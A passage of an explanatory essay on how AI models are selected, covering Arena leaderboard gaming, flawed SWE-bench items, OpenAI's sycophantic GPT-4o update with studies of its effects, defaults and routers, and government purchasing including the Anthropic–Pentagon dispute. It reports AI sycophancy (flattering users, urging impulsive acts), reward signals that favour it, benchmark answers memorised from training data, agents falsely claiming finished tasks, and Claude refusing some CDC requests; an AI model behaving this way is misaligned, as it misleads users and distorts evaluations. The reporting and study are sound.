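About three weeks later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They reported that a few companies had been testing many unreleased models on the site under codenames. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta between January and March 2025, all shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, Meta had 43. A company could look at the scores, release the variant it preferred and leave the others unpublished. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

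Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say their complaint began when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

### The best of ten equal models

Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten variants with the same true score, and each measured score is the true score plus independent random noise that follows a bell curve. Each variant has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above the true score, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%. The highest score therefore has about a 50% chance of being at least 1.5 standard deviations too high, and on average it is 1.54 standard deviations too high.

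The size of the noise depends on the number of votes, n. When a model faces opponents of similar strength, the standard deviation of its score is about:

σ = 2 ÷ √n × 400 ÷ ln 10 ≈ 347 ÷ √n points

| Equal variants tested | Average gain, in standard deviations | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
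| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues claimed a far larger gain from their simulation, roughly 100 points from ten variants in one passage and 50 points from twenty in another. The operators objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this choice determined the result. The operators' own simulation, based on real Arena votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple formula gives 14, so the operators' estimate of the effect of noise is much closer to the truth.

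Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, entering two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. With margins this wide, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. A company with two entries therefore has a fair chance of gaining several places by luck.

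When variants are equally good, the winner loses its whole advantage in a fresh set of votes, because heritability in the breeder's equation is zero. Variants usually do differ, however. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise has one of 11, heritability is 100 ÷ (100 + 121) = 0.45. The best of ten would score 23 points above the average variant and keep about 10 of those points when voters score it again. Arena regards this as a benefit, because it sees helping developers find their best model as part of a benchmark's job. But those 10 points measure how much voters like the model, and a developer can raise that without giving ordinary users a better product, as Maverick's customized version shows.

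Private selection inflates scores less when the variants resemble one another, and models from one family tend to get the same questions wrong on a fixed test. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 such variants can call for only as much caution as 5 to 19 independent ones. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by fixed tests. In 391 pairs, the difference was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even before allowing for private variants.

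### Training on the voters' questions

Unequal access to Arena's data may matter more than lucky scores. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI could appear in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a start-up. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with published weights together received 29.7%. Each battle shows the developer a real visitor's prompt, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

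To see how much such data helps, the team trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of material, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it from Arena. They tested the copies against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts collected from Arena. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, and the paper's summary reports the rise from the first to the last as a 112% gain. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training on more Arena data made them better at pleasing Arena's judges without improving their general knowledge.

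Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test in which another AI model picks the winner, so the result is not evidence about the live leaderboard. The objection is partly fair, although Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% between the two rankings. If the win rates did carry over, the gain would be about 200 points, far more than anything in the table above. A leading company's model, already trained on many conversations, would probably gain much less than a small one with no such data.

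The prompts are also an unrepresentative sample of what people need. Arena's visitors are disproportionately software developers, and the site limits the length of prompts. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of prompts mentioned *Star Trek* but none mentioned Chaucer.

### What the operators changed

Arena denied favouring anyone. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the rules, describes anonymous testing. But Arena also promised to state explicitly that companies could test several variants, which suggests the older rules were not clear about this.

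Part of the dispute was over which models count as open. Arena said that open models took part in 40.9% of battles and that the paper had wrongly put the share at 8.8%. The paper's similar figure of 8.9% covers only models whose developers publish everything needed to build them. Adding its 29.7% for models with published weights gives 38.6%, close to Arena's 40.9%.

In September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began discarding votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. It also began marking a score as preliminary until enough new votes came in if the company had tested the model anonymously before release. Arena had first promised to do this only for companies testing more than ten models at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a company that enters a model shortly before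 releasing it to confirm in writing that the entered and released versions are identical. Arena removes the score if they are not. Arena now publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had all but disappeared from battles when only 47 were officially retired.

Companies may still test several variants and receive the results in private, and they may withdraw a model before the test ends. Arena still gives them conversation data from those tests. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of variants, perhaps at three at a time. Fresh votes remove the luck from a published score, but a company that has seen more prompts still has an advantage.

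Arena has also changed its rankings to better reflect how people use models. Since May 2026 it has counted votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles partway through. These chats tend to involve longer and harder requests. In June it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks by signs of user satisfaction, such as whether users download the resulting file or have to ask again. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims to have finished a task.

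Behaviour can be a poor proxy too. Until September, one of Agent Arena's measures rewarded models for fixing a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Arena rewrote the measure to count every turn.

Arena's founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), thanks Google, Microsoft and other AI companies for support. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note for investors, says that companies on the leaderboard also pay Arena for private evaluations. Kennel clubs similarly earn fees from the breeders they regulate. Neither the paper nor the note shows that money has changed a model's rank.

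### Faulty coding tests

Fixed tests don't depend on voters' tastes, but they are useful only if they are sound. SWE-bench tests models on real faults reported in open-source software and checks each repair by running the project's own tests. Developers widely quoted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, summarise the reasons. OpenAI's team examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs. Leading models from several companies could also reproduce some official solutions, a sign that those solutions were in their training data.

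Landgrebe and Smith believe that human-level AI is impossible, and they use the audit to argue that rising scores prove little. The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard, so it amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set. That is still enough to distort the top of a ranking. Once the best models solve nearly all the sound problems, they can pull ahead mainly on the faulty ones, where having memorised the expected answer helps.

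Companies can move to harder tests, but the new scores are difficult to compare with the old ones. Leading models scored about 23% at the release of SWE-bench Pro, a successor that draws on code the public cannot see, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that some of the gap arises because the new problems are longer and harder.

### The same model on two harnesses

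The same model can also score differently depending on the harness, the software that gives it tasks, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers during a test. For example, a model might solve 60% of a set of problems on a standard harness that works the same way for every company's models, and 90% of them on a harness its developer designed to manage its memory better.

Both of these hypothetical scores would be useful. The standard harness score is fairer for comparing models, while the second may be closer to what a customer gets if the product includes the same features. Readers could be misled if they see a company's best score beside a rival's standard one. Arena deals with this by listing some OpenAI models twice on its coding leaderboard, with and without the company's Codex harness.

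### Do rankings decide which models succeed?

The clearest evidence that rankings have any influence comes from AI companies. Meta would have had little reason to customize a model for Arena's voters if a high rank had no value. Arena tells visitors that their votes on codenamed models can "directly influence which models move forward". This is Arena's own advertising, but it fits how the companies behave. In November 2024 a Gemini model took first place on the 14th, a ChatGPT model displaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model retook the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think that Google could hardly have led twice in a week without testing several variants at once.

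Evidence about customers is much weaker. Singh and colleagues, and Yang and Chen, say that leaderboards influence funding, but neither team measured this influence. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about how they chose models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew, and five had barely heard of leaderboards, but the three who worked on language processing felt pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked models. Eight researchers don't represent the companies that buy AI, and some of the colleagues who recommended models may have read a leaderboard first. Still, the interviews suggest that rankings influence some people more than others, much as show awards matter a lot in breeds with few dogs and very little in French bulldogs.

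Rankings may also select research ideas. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks shape which questions seem worth asking. Their example is from the late 1990s and early 2000s, when a rival method, the support vector machine, beat neural networks on the tests of the day and researchers turned away from neural networks. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. The example shows that a test can mislead a field for years, but also that an idea can recover after doing poorly on the test.

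### Why buyers may still want a leaderboard

Without independent rankings, buyers would depend mostly on what developers say about their own models. Developers can choose which tests to quote, and blind votes are harder to manipulate than advertisements. Lotfi and colleagues do not regard benchmarks as a mistake, since shared tests let researchers in different laboratories compare their work directly. Smith, Ermis and colleagues, who are critics of the leaderboard, wrote in conference slides about *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large-scale user evaluation can provide a valuable signal if operators do it properly.

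Arena is also easier to audit than a dog show. It has released well over a million votes, and Singh et al. and Chen et al. both used its public data to look for faults. No kennel club has published anything comparable on how its judges decide.

Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight researchers, who distrusted rankings but still used them as a rough guide. Seven wanted the rankings to show what each model costs. The statistics justify little more than a rough guide, since two models with 3,000 votes each must be about 18 points apart before the gap is clearly more than noise. A company can try the top few models on its own work before paying for one, whereas a family cannot try out several puppies before buying.

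## Platforms that choose the model for the user

Most people who use AI never compare models. They open a chatbot, a phone or a word processor and get whichever model the product's maker has put there. The maker has more direct power over which models people use than a leaderboard operator does, because it does not have to persuade anyone to act on a ranking. It also sees how millions of people respond to each model. Two episodes involving GPT-4o, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024, show how a platform uses those responses and how they can mislead it.

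### An update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT every few months. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the company added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

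OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and does not say how much of the shift came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

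Invented scores show how a small addition can have this effect. Suppose that an answer correcting the user's mistake scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while an answer agreeing with the mistake scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of w, the totals are:

Correcting: 0.8 + 0.4w

Agreeing: 0.6 + 0.9w

When ratings have no weight, the correction wins. Once their weight, w, exceeds 0.4, agreement wins, even though the main signal still counts for more than twice as much as the ratings at that threshold.

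Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. In A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI put its users' approval ahead of its testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

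The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should, and changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the fault could have reached a great many of them in those few days. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

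### The model that users wanted back

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the company reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. Only subscribers could use the restored model. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as known for a "people-pleasing communication style".

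These users were defending a milder version of the model than the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. OpenAI (2026) reports that they preferred the model's conversational style and warmth, and that they needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model. The second reason would apply to any tool that disappeared suddenly.

OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. Outside developers could still build it into their own products. OpenAI said it was retiring the model because newer ones had more personality and let users adjust how warm they sounded, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not mention sycophancy as a reason.

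The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence of what users wanted than it appears. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could use the model menu at the time, so most users could not have chosen GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. Even subscribers had to select GPT-4o themselves. If the percentage is of several hundred million users, it represents several hundred thousand people.

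The two episodes show the differences between what users rate highly, what they say they want, and what serves them, which a platform can easily confuse. In April, users rated the flattering update highly. When asked in general terms what they want, people often say truthfulness, which *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports was the most frequently mentioned value in an international survey about AI. But the subscribers who protested in August asked for warmth. Neither ratings nor protests measure what serves users.

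### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Researchers have since tested preferences with models that differ mainly in how much they agree with the user. In the clearest test of choice, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) asked 500 Americans to describe a personal problem and discuss it briefly with three chatbots in random order. One affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. All three ran on GPT-4o, and the participants knew them only as A, B and C.

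When asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of users chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. These users were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective. Most users therefore seem to have recognised roughly what each chatbot offered and chosen on other grounds, much as owners of flat-faced dogs often know about the breed's health problems.

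A platform does not keep gaining approval as it adds flattery. Naveed and Fain gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, and told two others to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. The baseline had no instructions about personality. They first tested how well each version kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong one. Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one version, and 198 others used one for feedback on two emails they had written.

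| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions that left the user less confident | Average gain in email score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

Users who discussed policy with the objective version rated it 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction on average, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and found it less respectful and less trustworthy. The sycophantic versions scored no better than the baseline, probably because the baseline already agreed with people a great deal. In one test it took the user's side 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. If ordinary training already makes a model as agreeable as users like, a platform that makes it more agreeable will reduce its accuracy without gaining users' approval.

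The email scores did not differ significantly between versions, so the experiment does not show that flattery produced worse writing. The emails were short and simple, so bad feedback could do little damage. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to agree. Users may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its disagreement. If so, a developer could recover much of the lost approval by making the model politer, without making it less accurate.

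### What agreement does to judgement

The best-known evidence of harm is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). The researchers first gave eleven widely used models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, so human agreement with the writers was zero by design. The models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, which is a high rate of disagreement with a clear verdict.

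They then recruited 800 people who could remember a real conflict they had been in. Each discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the others, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

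In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum, read a single reply and wrote to the other person. Among those who read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read an approving one. These effects on judgement did not change with the reply's style, warm or machine-like, or when readers were told that a human had written it. This suggests that labelling advice as AI-generated would not protect users from these effects.

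The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), one chatbot in the live chats was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from condemnation making people contrite. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the live chats, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been correct. The imagined conflicts avoid this second problem because readers of the forum had already judged them.

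Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot, and found smaller effects. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's point of view less. In the main trial, 1,364 Americans talked about personal problems for three weeks with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Compared with the neutral group, the affirming group became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), but spent no less time with other people and were no less humble about their own opinions.

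The researchers classed satisfaction as an exploratory measure before the trial began, so that result needs replicating. They also chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. A difference of 0.19 points matters little to one person, but it could matter more across hundreds of millions of users if it lasts and if ordinary conversations have the same effect. The trial could not establish whether either condition holds.

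Agreement can also stop people finding out that they are wrong. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers, which was that they were even. Someone who guesses "numbers that rise by two" will feel confirmed by 8, 10 and 12, but 14, 2 and 60 would show that the guess is too narrow. Participants who saw random examples of the rule found it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who worked with an ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot did no better than one told to supply confirming examples, and both left people more confident in their answers. This is the firmest evidence of harm among these studies because the puzzle has a correct answer, so no one has to judge who was right in a quarrel. However, a number puzzle is far from most uses of AI.

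Users often fail to notice that a chatbot is sycophantic. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied beginners solving technical problems. A vast majority could not tell a sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one, and they rated both equally helpful and reliable. Those who saw a difference tended to attribute it to how they had phrased their questions. Rathje, Ye and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, from three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* quotes their warning about people's "preference for and blindness to" sycophantic AI.

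Some people have good reason to value a chatbot's agreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9% of them, including from people who had lost confidence in work that the chatbot had praised. Others valued the same behaviour as easily available emotional support. A sympathetic chatbot may be better than nothing for somebody who has no one else to talk to, and the experiments above did not study such people separately.

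### How strongly a default binds

A default is what people get if they do nothing. Google puts its Gemini assistant on Android phones and in the Chrome browser, and Microsoft puts Copilot into Windows, its Edge browser and its office software. The best evidence of what this placement is worth comes from web search, where the US government sued Google over contracts that made it the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers.

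In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. According to his opinion in *United States v. Google*, about half of all American searches went through access points covered by contracts that made Google the default search engine, and Google paid $26.3 billion for these defaults in 2021. On Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default, Bing handled about 80% of searches, far above its share elsewhere. Google had estimated that it would lose 60% to 80% of its searches on Apple's devices if it were no longer the default there.

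None of these figures isolates the effect of a default. People who keep Edge may be unusually fond of Microsoft products or unusually indifferent to search engines, and Google's estimate was a forecast. In one well-known counterexample, Mozilla made Yahoo the default search engine for American Firefox users in 2014, then returned to Google three years later.

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment on why American desktop users stay with their search engine. Requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, 33% preferred to keep it. Many users whose default was switched to Bing never changed it back, and the researchers attribute this to inattention. Users therefore keep a default mainly because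 they do not think about it and have never tried the alternative, and much less because switching takes effort.

Mehta's remedies, announced in September 2025, left most of the defaults in place. Google could keep Chrome. It could also continue paying for placement, because he thought a ban would hurt the phone makers and browser developers that depend on the payments. He did not require Google to offer users a menu of search engines, which the experiment suggests would have achieved little. He forbade exclusive contracts for search and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors. His final judgment limited default contracts to one year. Google has appealed.

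The search experiment implies that users would choose better among AI models if they could try several. That is probably true of visible faults, such as slow or useless answers. It is much less likely to be true of sycophancy, because the people in Ibrahim's study tried three chatbots and most chose the one that agreed with them. After the April update, OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality, saying that "a single default can't capture every preference." Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that offering a choice of styles is unlikely to be enough and that developers will have to change the models themselves.

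### Routers, partners and menus

Some platforms choose a model for each request. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router, a program that sends each request either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length before answering. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5*, says the router takes the request's complexity into account and learns from signals such as when users switch models and which answers they prefer. Learning from preferences carries the risk that the April update exposed, though the router also learns from whether answers are correct.

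Within days of OpenAI introducing automatic routing, its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that the share of Plus subscribers using a reasoning model on a given day had risen from 7% to 24%. Plus subscribers had been able to pick such models from a menu for months, but most had not done so. Curiosity about a new model may explain part of the rise. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had switched off automatic routing for users on the free and cheapest plans and made the fast model their default. Fast models cost less to run, and a user who gets one usually cannot tell whether the slower model would have answered better.

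Other platforms license a model from a rival. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would form the basis of Apple's next generation of models, including those behind a more personal version of its assistant, Siri. Apple said that it had chosen Google's technology after careful evaluation. Google paid Apple to be the default search engine, but Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay Google about $1 billion a year for the model, which would give Apple more reason to care about quality. Siri's users will not choose the model, however, and they may have to change phones to avoid its faults.

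Even when an app lets users choose among models, a supplier can withdraw its own. Cursor, a program for writing software, lets programmers pick models from several companies. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. SpaceX's AI business makes the competing Grok models. Programmers who prefer OpenAI's models would then have to change their tools or their model, even if the quality of neither has changed.

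### When the platform's choice helps

A platform can do things for users that few could do for themselves. It can test models for security faults and refuse to send personal data to suppliers it does not trust. Apple, for example, said that its AI features would continue to run on its own devices and servers under the Gemini agreement. A platform can also send simple requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, which lowers the price if the platform passes on the saving. Users also don't have to choose between model names that mean nothing to them, and most ChatGPT users would have gained nothing from studying the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini.

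These benefits are largest where users can recognise a bad choice, as a programmer does within minutes when the code fails. A user who gets bad advice on a quarrel or a career may never find out, and the platform's figures on satisfaction and repeat use can improve while the advice gets worse.

According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, companies and universities move to the newest models automatically but can switch older ones back on for a limited time. Automatic updates bring corrections to people who would never have looked for them, but they can also break work that depended on the old model's behavior. A transition period is an easy way to reduce that harm, and users reasonably complained about the lack of one in August 2025.

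Since April 2025, OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This rule would have stopped the April update only if managers had taken their testers' unease seriously, and OpenAI still makes that judgement about models it wants to release.

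## Government and company buyers of AI

People who dislike ChatGPT can switch to a rival chatbot, but office workers often can't, because their employer has bought one AI product and blocked the rest. People whose applications an agency assesses with AI have no choice of product. Both groups depend on a purchasing office, which can demand tests and conditions that no individual customer could get.

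### Where users have a say

Officials or managers begin a purchase by writing down what the system must do. They compare offers, test some of them and negotiate a contract. Later, somebody must check that the system works and decide whether to renew. The table shows how much influence other people usually have at each step.

| Step | What the buyer decides | Staff who will use the system | People subject to it |
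|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The task, the budget and any limits | Sometimes give advice | Seldom have a voice |
| Evaluation | Which offer is best | May join a trial | None |
| Contract | Price, permitted uses, data rights and updates | Usually none | None |
| Use | Whether the system performs well enough | Can report faults | May be able to appeal |
| Renewal | Whether to keep, replace or drop it | Depends on whether anyone collects their reports | Depends on whether anyone counts their appeals |

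In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, issued two memoranda: *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) on buying AI, and *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) on using it. The first requires agencies to manage each purchase from the initial risk assessment to the end of the contract. According to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, agencies must also monitor performance and guard against lock-in, a dependence on one supplier that makes leaving expensive.

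Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. According to National Law Review, agencies must make sure a person can intervene, offer remedies or appeals to people affected by a decision, and stop using systems that don't meet the rules. They must also publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI and explain any waivers.

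Most of these protections begin after the purchase. A successful appeal corrects the decision about one person, and the agency reconsiders its supplier only if officials review the appeals together when the contract comes up for renewal. Neither memorandum covers national security systems, where people affected by the AI may never learn that an agency used it.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

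In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models agencies buy to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. OMB issued guidance on the order in December, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The guidance exempts some software, including models under free open-source licences.

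The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), relies mainly on disclosure. Companies that want contracts must measure and report political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies also ask suppliers to give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. Few other federal rules give users a direct role.

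There is a reasonable case for such a rule. Civil servants use these models to draft letters and summarise evidence, so a government has good reason not to buy one that slants the results. Asking for documents also interferes with developers less than telling them how to train a model. But someone has to decide what counts as neutral. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so a company that wants contracts has more reason to look for bias in one political direction than in the other.

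Enforcement is also weak. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Unless the agency supplies its own questions, a company can choose ones on which its model looks balanced, just as dog owners can withhold a bad X-ray from hip screening.

### Models for a dollar

The government has also bought AI for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for other agencies, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer a year's use of their models for $1. Google then offered its models for 47 cents per agency.

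At these prices an agency can afford to try several models side by side, which helps because the search-engine experiment suggested that people often stay with a product because they have never tried another. But an agency that pays a dollar has little reason to define its needs or test the product carefully first. By the time the supplier raises the price, staff may have built their work around the model. Whether the cheap deals were a bargain will depend on how easily agencies can leave and what they pay at renewal.

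### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

The biggest dispute over a government AI contract was about permitted uses. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human control.

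The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. The department's terms allowed more than the ordinary terms, including some offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited the two disputed uses.

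In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

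Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

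### What each side argued

The department's main concern was reliability. Michael argued that a supplier with its own moral limits could leave the military with a system that fails during an operation. According to him, Anthropic suggested in a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed a limit. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that backed the department, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of a critical system keeping control over lawful military uses.

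Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. It said it based the limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and that it did not question the department's expertise in military operations. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The evidence that Claude might fail at a critical moment was weak. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but the CDC was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one military operation, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. The government first suggested that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic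 has no access to a model once the department has installed it, so the government later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

The two sides also disagreed about who should protect the people affected by these uses. Soldiers and people under surveillance took no part in the negotiations. Hegseth's department answers to an elected president, unlike Anthropic, but Anthropic knows more about how its models go wrong. Cowen expects armies to favour obedient models, which fits a demand for all lawful uses. But the law still limits those uses, and Congress could tighten it. If suppliers set the limits, these would depend on which company won the contract.

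### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had designated it under two laws.

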